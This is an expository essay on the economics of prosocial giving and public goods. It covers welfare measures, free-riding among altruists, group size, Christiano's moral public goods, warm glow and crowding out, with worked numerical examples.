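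Popularity also matters when projects compete for a fixed pool. In an example from Miller and colleagues, two people use one good and a third person is the only user of another. Everyone else uses neither good but values the third person's benefit as much as their own. Suppose there are 25 people, the pool is 100, and each user of a good with funding F gets a benefit of ln(F + 1). The personal measure then assigns 67 to the good with two users and 33 to the other. Adding up prosocial utilities counts the third person's benefit 23 times, once for that person and once for each of the 22 people who use neither good, so the good with two users gets only 7 and the other gets 93.

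### Whose preferences count

Whether a welfare measure should give more weight to people whom many others care about is a moral question. Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, distinguishes people's personal preferences, which guide everyday behaviour and favour themselves, their family and their friends, from their moral preferences, which give everyone's interests the same weight. To find the moral preferences, Harsanyi asks people to choose between societies as if they had an equal chance of occupying any position in each. A rational person would then choose the society with the higher average utility.

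This argument gives people equal weight, but it doesn't by itself remove sympathy. Someone who imagines being one of the 22 admirers in the example above might also imagine enjoying the third person's good fortune. The utilities that Harsanyi averages come from personal preferences, which the essay describes as mostly not completely selfish. Miller and colleagues cite the essay in support of leaving sympathy out, but the only preferences it excludes outright are antisocial ones such as sadism, envy and malice. Its principle of preference autonomy favors counting sympathy, because it makes what a person wants the ultimate test of what is good for that person, and people often want good things for others.

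Harsanyi later took a stricter line, and in a note to *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, written in 1992, he excludes all "external preferences" from social utility. This is the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's term for preferences about what other people do or get. Harsanyi still treats altruism as genuine in the paper, noting that parents who make sacrifices do so mainly for their children's happiness, not their own. According to a summary by BLTC Research, Dworkin's reason for ignoring external preferences is again double counting. If everyone is to count for one, on this view, a person's wish to be rich should count, but a second person's wish about the first one's wealth should not.

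Michael Hanemann, an economist who works on valuation surveys, objects that a valuation based on altruism is as legitimate as one based on any other motive. Ng (1999) lends this side practical support by conceding that even someone whose ultimate aim is total happiness may do best, in most cases, to maximise what people prefer. Neither point justifies the one-sided measure for pure altruists, however, because their preferences include a dislike of the costs others bear. Fully respecting those preferences leads to the two-sided measure, which gives extra weight to people who are well liked.

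### Pareto efficiency by either kind of utility

Pareto efficiency does not require weighing one person's gain against another's. Economists can test for it using either personal net benefits or prosocial utilities.

When donors are pure altruists, a change that raises someone's net benefit and lowers nobody's also raises that person's prosocial utility and lowers nobody's. So any outcome that is efficient by prosocial utilities is also efficient by personal benefits. For the 25 donors, only a funding level of 49 can be efficient by either measure, because they could move from any other level to 49 and divide the cost so that everyone gained.

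The reverse does not always hold, because redistribution alone can sometimes raise everyone's prosocial utility. Bergstrom (1970), in *A Scandinavian Consensus Solution for Efficient Income Distribution Among Nonmalevolent Consumers*, points out that if two people both care about a third, the third person's income is like a public good to them. Suppose Dan and Eve each put a weight of 0.6 on Finn's net benefit and none on each other's. Neither would give Finn 1 alone, since the gift costs 1 and brings the giver only 0.6. If both give 1, Finn gains 2, which is worth 1.2 to each giver, so each has a net gain of 0.2. The starting point was therefore inefficient by prosocial utilities, even though it was efficient by personal benefits because Finn could gain only at someone else's expense.

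This can make a useless project look worthwhile. If Dan and Eve also paid 0.05 each for one, the whole package would still leave all three better off. Bergstrom's 2004 paper therefore starts from a distribution of money that no transfer could improve for everyone. Under standard convexity assumptions, providing more of a public good from that starting point can benefit everyone only if the sum of private marginal benefits is at least the marginal cost.

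The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the sum is less than the cost, and a larger amount of the good could make everyone better off. Because the sum is less than the cost, the group could also make everyone better off by cutting the good slightly and sharing the savings. Some mixture of the cut and the increase would leave the good at its original size, and convexity implies that everyone would prefer this mixture to the starting point. But the mixture only redistributes money, and no redistribution from the starting point could make everyone better off.

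The theorem determines the direction of change, but not whether every project is worthwhile. A large project can fail the private test and still leave everyone better off by their prosocial utilities. This cannot happen when sympathy is equal and benefits are measured in money, because the sum of prosocial utilities is then (1 + B) times the personal measure. Any change that everyone welcomes must therefore raise the personal measure too. Transfers among the 25 donors leave that sum unchanged, so every division of the cost at F = 49 is efficient by both tests.

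### Judging by personal benefits

From here on, social welfare means the personal measure. It gives everyone equal weight and can be calculated without knowing the sympathy weights. It agrees with the two-sided measure when sympathy is equal and donors care about each other's overall welfare. Under the personal measure, the best level in the 25-donor example is 49 for every prosocial budget, so any change in efficiency comes from what donors do. Daske's *The Incentive Costs of Welfare Judgments* (2021) examines how the choice of measure affects the incentives a funding scheme can offer.

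Some conclusions depend on the choice of welfare measure, especially the finding that quadratic funding over-provides when donors are prosocial. By the one-sided measure, the same funding level is exactly right. If donors care about the particular good that others receive but not about what others pay, the target under the personal measure is too low, and the donors themselves want some of the funding counted as over-provision.

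## What prosocial donors give without matching funds

Prosocial donors go on giving after selfish donors would have stopped. How much more they give depends mainly on the prosocial budget B.

### The stopping rule

A donor who gives stops where the next unit adds exactly its cost of 1 to their prosocial utility:

α_i1 u_1′(F) + α_i2 u_2′(F) + … + α_iN u_N′(F) = 1

For donors who give nothing, the left side is 1 or less.

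If the donors are identical, every marginal benefit is the same u′(F). One donor's weights, including the 1 on themselves, add up to 1 + B, so the condition becomes

(1 + B)u′(F) = 1

At the best funding level, N × u′(F) = 1. Equilibrium giving reaches this level only if B = N − 1. If donors sympathize equally with everyone else, this means they value each other person's benefit as much as their own. If B is smaller, a donor counts only a fraction (1 + B)/N of what the group gains from another unit of funding, so the good remains under-provided.

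For the 25 donors, (1 + B) × 2/(F + 1) = 1, so F = 1 + 2B.

| Prosocial budget B | Funding level | Share of best funding | Welfare | Share of best welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 33.7 | 23% |
| 1 | 3 | 6% | 66.3 | 45% |
| 2 | 5 | 10% | 84.6 | 58% |
| 3 | 7 | 14% | 97.0 | 66% |
| 6 | 13 | 27% | 119.0 | 81% |
| 12 | 25 | 51% | 137.9 | 94% |
| 24 | 49 | 100% | 146.6 | 100% |

Modest sympathy raises welfare substantially but leaves the good underfunded. At B = 2, welfare is two and a half times the selfish level, but the good gets only a tenth of its optimal funding. Reaching half of the maximum welfare takes a budget of about 1.3, and reaching 90 per cent takes about 9.4. If donors care about one another's whole utility, a budget of 0.9 brings welfare to 83 per cent of the maximum.

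The two shares in the table rise together because the best level stays at 49, but in other cases they may not. *Does Altruism Mitigate Free-riding and Welfare Loss?* (Temimi, 2001) shows that in a model with warm glow, where donors also enjoy the act of giving, a change in preferences can bring funding closer to the best level and still increase the welfare loss.

The shortfall also appears in models that do not measure benefits in money. *Contribution to a public good with altruistic preferences* (Banerjee 2025) studies people who divide their income between private spending and a public good, and who care about what others get from both. More altruism raises total funding, but if everyone gives, the total is still below the best level. In Banerjee's 2021 working paper on the same model, each person would give up 1/(1 + α(n − 1)) units of private spending for one more unit of the good in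 equilibrium, and 1/n at the best level, where n is the number of people and α is the weight each person puts on each other person. For 25 people and a budget α(n − 1) of 2, these amounts are 1/3 and 1/25.

### When a little sympathy changes nothing

In the 25-donor example, even selfish donors give something, so any increase in B raises funding. For other goods, donors need a minimum amount of sympathy before anyone gives. Suppose each person's benefit were only 0.1 ln(F + 1). The first unit would be worth 2.5 to the group, and the best funding level would be 1.5. But that unit would be worth only 0.1 to a selfish donor, and a prosocial donor would give only if (1 + B) × 0.1 were above 1, so funding would stay at zero for any B up to 9.

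Dixit and Levin (2016), in *Social Creation of Pro-Social Preferences for Collective Action*, find a similar threshold in a game where people divide their effort between private work and a public good that makes everyone's private work more productive. If the players are selfish, nobody works on the public good and each gets a utility of 0.75, compared with 1 at the best outcome. From the selfish equilibrium, a player who makes the first unit of public effort gives up 1, and the group gains 1.5. A player who counts a fraction (1 + B)/n of the group's gain will therefore make the effort only if that fraction is above 2/3.

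With 25 players, the fraction passes 2/3 when B passes 15.7. More sympathy then moves the equilibrium steadily towards the best outcome, which it reaches at B = 24. The 2/3 threshold comes from the payoffs Dixit and Levin chose, but some threshold will exist whenever the first unit is worth much less to a selfish person than it costs.

### When donors differ

Suppose donor i's personal benefit is β_i ln(F + 1), where a larger β_i means that i values the good more. Donor i's prosocial utility is then v_i ln(F + 1), with

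v_i = α_i1 β_1 + α_i2 β_2 + … + α_iN β_N

This v_i is donor i's weighted valuation. Donor i stops giving when F reaches v_i − 1, so the donor with the highest weighted valuation pays for everything. Miller and colleagues use this result to calculate direct giving in their simulations.

A group's average sympathy can therefore be irrelevant. If one of the 25 donors has a budget of 2 and the other 24 are selfish, funding is 5, the same as if all 25 had a budget of 2. The sympathetic donor pays the full 5 for a personal benefit of 3.58, and the others each get 3.58 without paying. A single donor with a budget of 24 would raise funding to the best level at a personal loss of 41.2, though the donor would need to be rich for the model to apply.

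#### A donor who gains nothing personally

Suppose β_i is 10 for Ann, 20 for Ben and 40 for Cara, the same as their park values earlier. With the same sympathy weights as before, their weighted valuations are 20, 25 and 40. Cara pays for the whole park and stops at F = 39, while the best level is 69. Ann's and Ben's sympathy has no effect because their weighted valuations are still below Cara's.

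Now suppose Ann moves to another city. She no longer uses the park, but she misses her old neighbours and puts a weight of 0.7 on each of them.

| Person | Own valuation | Weights on the others | Weighted valuation | Stops giving at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0.7 on Ben, 0.7 on Cara | 42 | F = 41 |
| Ben | 20 | 0.5 on Ann | 20 | F = 19 |
| Cara | 40 | none | 40 | F = 39 |

Ann now pays 41 for a park she never visits. If she gave nothing, Cara would pay 39, so Ann's gift raises funding by only 2, and the other 39 replaces money Cara would have spent. Cara gains 40.95, Ben gains 0.98 and Ann loses 41, so total welfare rises by 0.93.

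Ann would be much happier if she could convince Cara not to count on her giving. Her prosocial utility is 116.0 when she pays 41 and would be 154.9 if Cara paid 39. But Cara knows that Ann will fund the park if nobody else does, so Cara keeps her money.

Hindriks and Pancs (2001), in *Free Riding on Altruism and Group Size*, find an even starker result for altruists who commit to giving regardless of what others do. Their gifts completely crowd out selfish people's gifts, so altruism doesn't change how much of the good is provided. In the park example, if Ann committed to giving 20, Cara would cut her gift from 39 to 19, and funding would stay at 39. Ann would increase funding only if she committed more than 39, because Cara would then have nothing left to withdraw. Hindriks and Pancs's result has a similar exception for groups where altruists are so common that selfish people never give.

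#### Can direct giving overshoot?

If no donor puts a weight above 1 on anyone else, no weighted valuation can exceed the sum of everyone's valuations, so direct giving cannot over-provide the good in this model. It reaches the best level only if at least one donor puts a weight of 1 on everybody else who benefits. Banerjee finds over-provision at lower weights when incomes are very unequal and rich donors cannot give money directly to the poor.

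### The linear game

The linear game used in laboratories has no gradual stopping point, because the marginal return m/n never falls. A player who adds one unit gives up 1 and counts a benefit of (1 + B) × m/n. If that benefit is above 1, the player gives everything, and if it is below 1, the player gives nothing. Giving everything is therefore an equilibrium if

B ≥ n/m − 1

In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, with ten students and a doubled pot, the threshold is 10/2 − 1 = 4. A budget of 4, spread evenly, puts a weight of about 0.44 on each of the other nine students. A student with a budget of exactly 4 is indifferent between keeping a unit and giving it. If all ten have the same budget, they all give everything when that budget is above the threshold and nothing when it is below, so a shared budget cannot by itself explain the partial gifts that people make in experiments.

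The threshold is well below n − 1, which is 9 for this group. Each unit given is worth m to the group, which is more than 1, however much the others have given. A player can therefore ignore part of the benefit to others and still find giving worthwhile. In the 25-donor example, the last unit before F = 49 is worth exactly 1 to the group, so a donor who ignores any of that value stops too soon. The linear threshold approaches n − 1 only as m falls towards 1.

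This makes it risky to infer from a linear experiment that sympathy solves the funding problem. A budget of 4 is enough for ten students to reach the best outcome, but it brings the 25 donors only to F = 9, or 18 per cent of the funding they need.

#### The selfishness level

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, ask the reverse question of how much players must care about social welfare for the best outcome to be stable. They add s times the sum of all players' payoffs to each player's own payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest s at which some Nash equilibrium of the new game maximizes social welfare.

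To calculate the selfishness level, Apt and Schäfer start at the best outcome and look at each way a player could gain by departing from it. The appeal factor is the player's gain divided by the group's loss. A player has no reason to depart if s, the added concern for the group, is at least as large as the appeal factor, so the largest appeal factor determines the selfishness level. If a game has several best outcomes, they use the one where the largest appeal factor is smallest.

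In the linear game, a player who withholds one unit gains 1 − m/n, and the group loses m − 1. The selfishness level is therefore

s = (1 − m/n)/(m − 1)

For the ten students, s is 0.8/1 = 0.8. This weight on the sum of all payoffs differs from the weight of 0.44 on another person because the sum includes the player's own payoff. A player counts their own payoff 1 + s times and each other player's payoff s times, so the weight on another person relative to oneself is s/(1 + s), which for the students is 0.8/1.8, or 0.44.

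The two thresholds match for any n and m. Substituting the formula for s gives

s/(1 + s) = (n − m)/(m(n − 1))

and multiplying by the n − 1 other players gives B = n/m − 1. Apt and Schäfer's players also care about what others pay, but in this game that makes no difference.

#### When the level is infinite

The 25-donor example has an infinite selfishness level. At F = 49, a donor who gives 1.96 less gains 1.88 while the group loses 0.04, so the appeal factor is about 48. If the donor gives 0.1 less, the donor gains 0.096 and the group loses 0.0001, so the appeal factor is about 960. The appeal factor grows without limit as the cut gets smaller, because welfare is almost flat near its maximum. Apt and Schäfer find the same pattern in a version of the tragedy of the commons, where people overuse a shared resource.

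Reaching the best welfare requires an infinite s, which is consistent with the earlier condition that B must be 24. The weight s/(1 + s) is below 1 for any finite s, so the total weight on the other 24 people stays below 24. But a finite s can still bring the group close to the best welfare. At s = 1, each donor gives every other person half the weight they give themselves, and the group gets 94 per cent of the best welfare. At s = 9, it gets 99.8 per cent.

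Apt and Schäfer suggest that future work use a more informative measure, the ratio of the highest possible welfare to the welfare of the best equilibrium at each value of s. For the 25 donors, this ratio falls from 4.36 at s = 0 to 1.06 at s = 1.

### Why altruists free-ride on each other

The 25 donors with a budget of 2 stop giving at F = 5. At that point, a small increase in funding is worth 1 per unit to each of them, with 1/3 coming from personal benefit and 2/3 from sympathy for others. Paying for it also costs 1 per unit, so a donor gains nothing by giving more. If someone else pays, the donor still gets the benefit of 1, minus 1/12 for sympathy with the payer's expense, because each donor puts a weight of 1/12 on any other person. That leaves a gain of about 0.92 per unit, so all 25 would like someone else to give more.

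The donors would welcome an agreement that binds everyone. If each of the 25 donors gave another 0.04, funding would rise from 5 to 6, and each would receive an extra 0.31 in personal benefit. But any one donor would do better still, even by their own prosocial utility, by breaking the agreement while the other 24 kept it.

Strong sympathy can turn free-riding into a waiting game. Bob and Sally's radio station cost 150 and was worth 100 to each of them. Suppose each now puts a weight of 0.6 on the other's net benefit, including what the other pays. If both agree to pay, they split the bill. Bob's prosocial utility is then:

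| | Sally pays | Sally does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Bob pays | 40 | 10 |
| Bob does not pay | 70 | 0 |

Bob would now rather buy the station alone than go without it. But if he expects Sally to buy it, he prefers to let her pay the whole bill, and Sally feels the same way about him. The game has two equilibria in which one of them pays 150 and the other pays nothing.

The game also has a third equilibrium, in which each pays with a probability of 1/4. There is then a 56 per cent chance that neither pays, although either would have bought the station if they had known the other would not. Bob becomes indifferent about which of them pays only at a weight of 1. If he cared about Sally's enjoyment but not her costs, he would prefer her to pay even at that weight.

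#### Sympathy as a public good

Being the only sympathetic person in a group is expensive, as it was for the donor who paid 5 for a benefit of 3.58. Dixit and Levin argue that, for the same reason, no parent wants their child to be the only prosocial one in a generation of free-riders, but every parent may vote for a tax that pays schools to teach all children to care about others. In their model, the cost of this teaching rises without limit as children come closer to valuing everyone equally, so parents always choose to stop short of that point.

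Dixit and Levin first consider parents who make this decision once. If teaching costs too much, the parents do none of it. Otherwise, they teach children to count at least 82 per cent of the group's gain, because counting less than two-thirds would not change the children's behaviour.

They then consider founders who write a constitution that sets the same tax for every generation, and who judge the result by prosocial utility. At some costs, these founders choose a tax that funds sympathy too weak to make anyone contribute to the public good. In one case, each person pays a tax of 0.31, which cuts their personal utility from 0.75 to 0.44. The founders still count this as an improvement, because everyone now takes pleasure in the personal utility that everyone else has left.

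## Group size, in-group loyalty and private substitutes

With a prosocial budget of 2, the 25 donors reach a tenth of the best funding level, but a much larger group with the same budget achieves almost nothing. For a different kind of good, donors can achieve most of what is possible with even less sympathy per person.

### A fixed budget or a fixed weight

When n identical donors stop giving, the next unit is worth n/(1 + B) to the group and costs 1. How this ratio changes as the group grows depends on which part of a donor's sympathy stays constant:

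- With a fixed budget B, the ratio rises in proportion to n, without limit.
- With a fixed weight α on each person, the ratio is n/(1 + (n − 1)α), which settles near 1/α.

A budget of 2 and a weight of 1/12 coincide among 25 donors but come apart in larger groups:

| People | Best funding | Funding with B = 2 | Worth of next unit | Funding with α = 1/12 | Worth of next unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
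| 25 | 49 | 5 | 8.3 | 5 | 8.3 |
| 100 | 199 | 5 | 33 | 17.5 | 10.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,999 | 5 | 333 | 167.5 | 11.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,999,999 | 5 | 333,333 | 166,668 | 12.0 |

With a fixed budget, a million donors give no more in total than 25 donors, and welfare falls from 58 to 13 per cent of the optimum. With a fixed weight, funding settles at about a twelfth of the optimal level, but welfare rises to 88 per cent of the optimum. Because benefits are logarithmic, a twelvefold shortfall always reduces each person's benefit by about 5, which becomes a smaller share of the total benefit per person as that total grows.

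Neither assumption fits very large groups well. A weight of 1/12 on each of a million people adds up to a budget of more than 83,000. Christiano (2020), in *Moral public goods*, presents the problem as a choice between two poor descriptions of ordinary donors. Either they value themselves more than ten million times as much as a stranger, in which case almost no donation makes sense, or they care about themselves less than 1 per cent as much as about the rest of the world combined, and would gladly give up their own future to make everyone else's life slightly better.

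In *Giving gifts to groups*, Andreoni (2007) measured where people fall between the two assumptions. In the experiment, 120 laboratory participants each made 24 decisions about dividing tokens between themselves and one to nine others, each of whom received the full amount passed. Andreoni assumed that a gift of x to each of n people counts as much as a gift of n^b × x to one person, so b is 0 under a fixed budget and 1 under a fixed weight. Among the 109 participants who were not perfectly selfish, a fixed budget best described 25 per cent and a fixed weight 17 per cent. The best single estimate of b for the whole sample was 0.68, which means that doubling the number of recipients raised total concern by about 60 per cent.

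If the 25 donors' budget of 2 grew at that rate, the next unit would be worth 16 to a group of 100, 38 to a group of 1,000 and about 360 to a group of a million. The ratio still has no upper limit, but it rises far more slowly than with a fixed budget. The figure for a million is a very long extrapolation from an estimate based on at most nine recipients.

### A thousand nobles and a million peasants

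With a fixed budget, people can refuse to give and still want everyone to give. Christiano imagines a kingdom of 1,000 nobles and 1,000,000 peasants, where each noble earns 10,000 times as much as a peasant. Welfare is the logarithm of income, so an extra coin adds 10,000 times as much to a peasant's welfare as to a noble's. Each noble cares as much about all the peasants together as about themselves, so the budget is 1 and the weight on each peasant is one millionth.

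A noble who gives away one coin therefore values the peasants' gain at 10,000/1,000,000, or 1 per cent, of the loss, so no noble gives. But if all 1,000 nobles give a coin, each still loses one coin while the peasants receive 1,000, and each noble values the peasants' gain at ten times the loss. Christiano calls redistribution in this kingdom a moral public good because all the nobles want it to happen, even though they get nothing from it personally.

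How much would they want? If every noble hands over a fraction t of their income to the peasants, a noble's prosocial utility changes by

ln(1 − t) + ln(1 + 10t)

This is highest at t = 0.45, where each noble keeps the income of 5,500 peasants and each peasant's income rises from 1 to 5.5. Christiano's own example is a 90 per cent tax on everyone, shared out equally. The nobles only just prefer this to no tax, because they value the peasants' gain at 2.30 and their own loss at 2.29. Christiano therefore takes the argument to support redistribution of around 50 per cent, not 99.

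The example works for a wide range of sympathy among the nobles. A noble welcomes at least a small common tax if B is above 0.1, but gives alone only if B is above 100. The upper limit is 1,000 times the lower one because there are 1,000 nobles. In a country with millions of taxpayers, it would be millions of times the lower one.

Mollerstrom, Strulov-Shlain and Taubinsky (2021), in *Preferences for Giving Versus Preferences for Redistribution*, tested the same contrast online with 1,600 people. They put participants in groups of 4 or 200. Half of each group was rich, with 350 cents, and half was poor, with 10 cents. A rich player could pay 80, 100 or 120 cents to create a gift of 100 cents, split among all the poor players. Participants chose to give 33.4 per cent of the time in the small groups and 15.1 per cent in the large ones. They also voted on whether every rich player should pay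 the same price so that each poor player would get 100 cents. In the small groups 50.9 per cent voted in favour, compared with 48.9 per cent in the large ones.

These results favour a fixed budget. Under a fixed weight, group size should not have affected gifts, since the poor gained 100 cents in total either way. Support for the vote should also have risen under a fixed weight, since the vote helped 100 poor people instead of 2. By Andreoni's estimate, total concern should have grown about seventeenfold between the two group sizes, but the votes show no sign of that.

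The wording of the question also affected giving. In groups of 200, participants gave to "a random one" of the poor players 34.4 per cent of the time, but to "your paired" player 48.7 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as in groups of 4. Donors seem to divide their concern among the people they have in mind, who may not include everyone the gift could reach.

Foreign aid fits Christiano's argument less well. Voters in a small country can do little about world poverty even by taxing themselves, so the argument implies that small countries should spend a smaller share of income on aid than large ones. But Norway, Luxembourg and Sweden have been among the most generous donors relative to income.

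### Who has to coordinate

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) extends the argument to a distant future, after an intelligence explosion, when people decide how to use whole galaxies. Forethought traces the argument back to Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that people might all be willing to help relieve poverty if everyone else did. Christiano was arguing against a claim by Friedman's son David that donations can help the poor as well as taxes can.

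Suppose a million people each value a private project, such as simulations of themselves, 1,000 times as much as a good that everyone values. Acting alone, each funds the private project. If all switch, each gets a million times as much of the shared good as one person could buy, and so ends up 1,000 times better off by their own standards. A more detailed example divides $100 trillion among basic needs, private projects and the shared good:

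| Who controls the money | Basic needs | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | The rest | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Here people value their private projects 5 billion times as much as the shared good, so they gain from switching to the shared good only if at least 5 billion of them switch together. Forethought concludes that power should be widely spread, but under one or a few governments that can tax people to fund the goods they vote for.

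Voluntary agreements look less promising. An assurance contract commits people to pay only if enough others sign. If it requires everyone's signature, a single refusal voids it. If it requires 90 per cent, each person may decline to sign in the hope that enough others will. Forethought models 1,000 people who value the shared good 1 per cent as much as their private projects, and finds that such a contract takes effect about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value the good 0.001 per cent as much, it almost never does, although each signatory would pay $1 and receive $900 worth of benefit. Social pressure can help, but Forethought expects it to work only in communities of hundreds or thousands.

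Forethought also considers people who cannot communicate with each other. In evidential cooperation in large worlds, a person treats their own choice as evidence of what similar decision-makers elsewhere in the universe will choose. Keeping the money is then a sign that the others are keeping theirs, so free-riding loses its appeal. Even a sole ruler would have a reason to fund the shared good, but only if they accepted this unusual form of reasoning and believed that enough distant strangers think alike.

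The case for spreading power depends on people's preferences. Suppose 1,000 units of wealth are available, and each person first wants 1 unit for private use, which they value over a hundred times as much as a unit spent on the shared good. A sole ruler would spend 1 unit privately and 999 on the shared good, whereas 100 people would spend 100 privately and 900 on the shared good, even if they coordinated. Forethought also thinks most donors today give a fixed share of their income regardless of what it achieves, and coordination does not make such donors give more.

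A large coalition may also fail to form because its potential members prefer a smaller one. In one of Forethought's examples, a nationalist values a unit of national benefit at 0.01 and a unit of a universal good at 0.0001. An agreement with 1 billion fellow nationals turns the nationalist's contribution into 10 million units of value, while an agreement with all 10 billion people yields only 1 million.

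### Two groups that mostly care about their own

Tilman and colleagues work out what such loyalty does to a good that two groups share. Each person has a fixed amount of time or money and divides it between private spending x and public spending z. Each group has n members, and a unit of public spending adds λ_o to the good in the spender's own group and λ_c to the good in the other group. The second number measures the spillover. If everyone spends z, each group has a total of Z = (λ_o + λ_c)nz. A person's income is

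y = [a x^ρ + b (Z/n^θ)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The constants a and b set the importance of private and public spending. The exponent θ measures congestion, from θ = 0, where everyone enjoys the whole of Z, to θ = 1, where each person gets only an equal share of it. The exponent ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily private spending can replace the public good. People need the two in nearly fixed proportions when σ is near 0 and can easily substitute one for the other when σ is very large.

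People put a weight γ_o on the income of each member of their own group and γ_c on each outsider's. Out of all the benefit that a unit of public spending creates, a person therefore counts the fraction

f = [λ_o(1 + (n − 1)γ_o) + λ_c nγ_c] / [n(λ_o + λ_c)]

With a single group, people count a fraction f = (1 + B)/n of the benefit they create. The equations of Tilman and colleagues then imply that the ratio of public to private spending equals f^σ times the best ratio. Suppose f is a twentieth. At σ = 0.1, the ratio is still 74 per cent of the best one, because people with no good private alternative need the public good so badly that they fund most of it even for selfish reasons. At σ = 2, it is 0.25 per cent, because people with a good alternative switch to it as soon as the public good looks slightly worse.

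Tilman and colleagues measure success by the fraction of the welfare gap closed. This is the rise in total income above the selfish outcome, divided by the rise that full sympathy would bring. One of their examples has two groups of 750, with γ_c = 0.05, λ_o = 1, λ_c = 0.8, θ = 4/3, a = 1/2 and b = 3. Their formulas give these results:

| Weight on own group | σ = 0.1 | σ = 2 | σ = 4 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
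| 0 | 60% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 72% | 11% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 70% | 22% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 80% | 22% |

A weight of 0.05 on everybody closes most of the gap when the good has no close private substitute. When the substitute is near-perfect, more than three-quarters of the gap can remain even if people value their whole group as much as themselves.

The weight of 0.05 is small per person, but over 1,499 others it adds up to a budget of about 75. If each person instead had a budget of 2, divided evenly among the others, they would close only 19 per cent of the gap at σ = 0.1 and 0.3 per cent at σ = 2. The conclusion that a little sympathy closes much of the gap when substitutes are poor therefore depends on the weight per person staying fixed as the group grows, which the votes in Mollerstrom and colleagues' experiment do not support.

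Spillovers matter most when private substitutes are good. In another example, the groups have 12 members each, people put a weight of 0.01 on outsiders, and a = 1, b = 0.8, λ_o = 1 and θ = 6/5. As the weight people put on their own group approaches 1, the gap closes almost completely at any σ if none of the good spills over. If public spending helps both groups equally, 90 per cent of the gap closes at σ = 1.1 but only 24 per cent at σ = 5.

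#### Levees and emissions

Tilman and colleagues apply the model to climate change. A coastal town can protect itself from storm surges with a levee, which serves everyone, or households can raise their own homes. The two are close substitutes, so the model predicts that sympathy will do little to fund the levee, even where the levee is the better investment, and that the town will probably have to pay for it from public funds. Cutting emissions has few private substitutes, so they expect sympathy to be more effective there.

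The optimism about emissions depends partly on assuming only two groups. If there were instead 200 equal countries, and people cared fully about their compatriots and not at all about foreigners, f would be 1/200 for a good that benefits every country equally. The ratio of public to private spending would be 59 per cent of its best value at σ = 0.1, but only 0.3 per cent at σ = 1.1. National loyalty would therefore support much public spending only if private substitutes were extremely poor.

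People in the model also have no way to help their neighbours except through the public good. The climate model in *Paradoxical effects of altruism on efforts to mitigate climate change* (2022) lets people give money to their neighbours directly. Those who care only about a limited circle then act on their altruism mostly through these transfers, which reduce inequality but take money away from protecting the climate. More altruism reliably improves climate protection only if everyone cares about everyone else.

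*Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality* (2020) reports experimental evidence that groups cooperate less when their members can solve a shared problem privately.

### Donors who specialise

All these models have one public good, so every donor can rely on the others to fund it. Real donors choose among many causes, and Chung (2024), in *Differentiated Public Goods*, argues that this reduces free-riding. Someone who cares most about animal welfare cannot rely on a neighbour who gives only to environmental causes to fund it, even if the neighbour also likes animals.

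Chung's simplest example has two people and two goods, with funding levels x and y. The first person values the pair at min(x, 2y) and the second at min(2x, y), and the same concave benefit curve is then applied to each value. The first person pays for x and the second for y, and in equilibrium x = y. An extra unit of x would then not benefit the second person, whose value is limited by y. The first person therefore receives the entire marginal benefit of their own gift and gives the optimal amount, as does the second, even though both are selfish and do not coordinate.

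Chung describes this result as extreme. If several people share each favourite, they free-ride on one another. If preferences are smoother, each gift also benefits people the giver ignores.

Most of the underfunding remains in a variation on the example of 25 selfish donors in which they favour different causes. Suppose each donor's benefit is 2 ln(F + 1) from a favourite cause and 0.2 ln(F + 1) from each of the others, where F is the funding that cause receives. With five causes and five supporters each, every cause receives 1, for a total of 5, which is 8 per cent of the best total of 65. With 25 causes and one supporter each, the total is 25, or 17 per cent of the best total of 145. When all the donors share one good, they provide only 2 per cent of the best funding. All 25 donors must give when each has a separate favourite cause, whereas a single donor could have provided all the funding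 for the shared good.

Giving in a large society therefore depends on the number of people per cause. In Chung's model of a growing city, if newcomers are like the existing residents, the share of income that each person gives shrinks towards zero, much as Andreoni found in 1988 for a single good. If newcomers bring new priorities, there is an equilibrium in which giving stays above a fixed share of income however large the city becomes.

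Different priorities help only if people do not dislike one another's causes. Chung considers pairs of people who care more about their own cause when other causes they like do well. Two people with different favourites then give more than two with the same favourite, and both are better off if each values the other's cause at least half as much as their own. But if each person's cause harms the other, as with abortion rights and gun rights in Chung's example, each gift discourages the other person from giving. Each cause then gets less than it would if both people favoured it, and welfare is lower than when people share a favourite or like each other's causes.

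## Crowding out, warm glow and unequal incomes

The 25 donors give the same amount whether they are rich or poor, because the model measures benefits in money. *On the private provision of public goods* (Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian, 1986) drops that assumption. Its best-known conclusion is that some taxes and transfers do not change how much money a public good receives.

### Why small transfers change nothing

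Each donor has an income w_i and divides it between private spending x_i and a contribution c_i. Utility depends on private spending and on the funding level, U(x_i, F). If everyone else together gives R, then F = R + c_i, and the budget x_i + c_i = w_i becomes

x_i + F = w_i + R

The right side is the donor's social income. The donor acts as if they had w_i + R to divide between private spending and the good, except that they cannot choose an F below R, because they cannot take back other people's gifts. The F a donor prefers therefore depends only on the sum w_i + R, not on how much of it is their own money.

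Suppose 30 of income moves from one donor to another, and the first then gives 30 less while the second gives 30 more. The first donor has lost 30 of income, but other people's gifts have risen by 30, so their social income is unchanged. The second donor's social income is unchanged too, because the gain in income offsets the fall in other people's gifts. Both still want the same F, so neither has a reason to adjust further. This is the only equilibrium as long as people want more of both private goods and the public good when they are richer.

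The same reasoning applies to a lump-sum tax, whose amount does not depend on what the donor does. If the government spends the revenue on the good, each donor cuts their gift by exactly the amount they are taxed.

*Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2019) credits Peter Warr with first proving this neutrality result in 1983. The result requires that money moves only among people who give, and that nobody loses more than they were giving.

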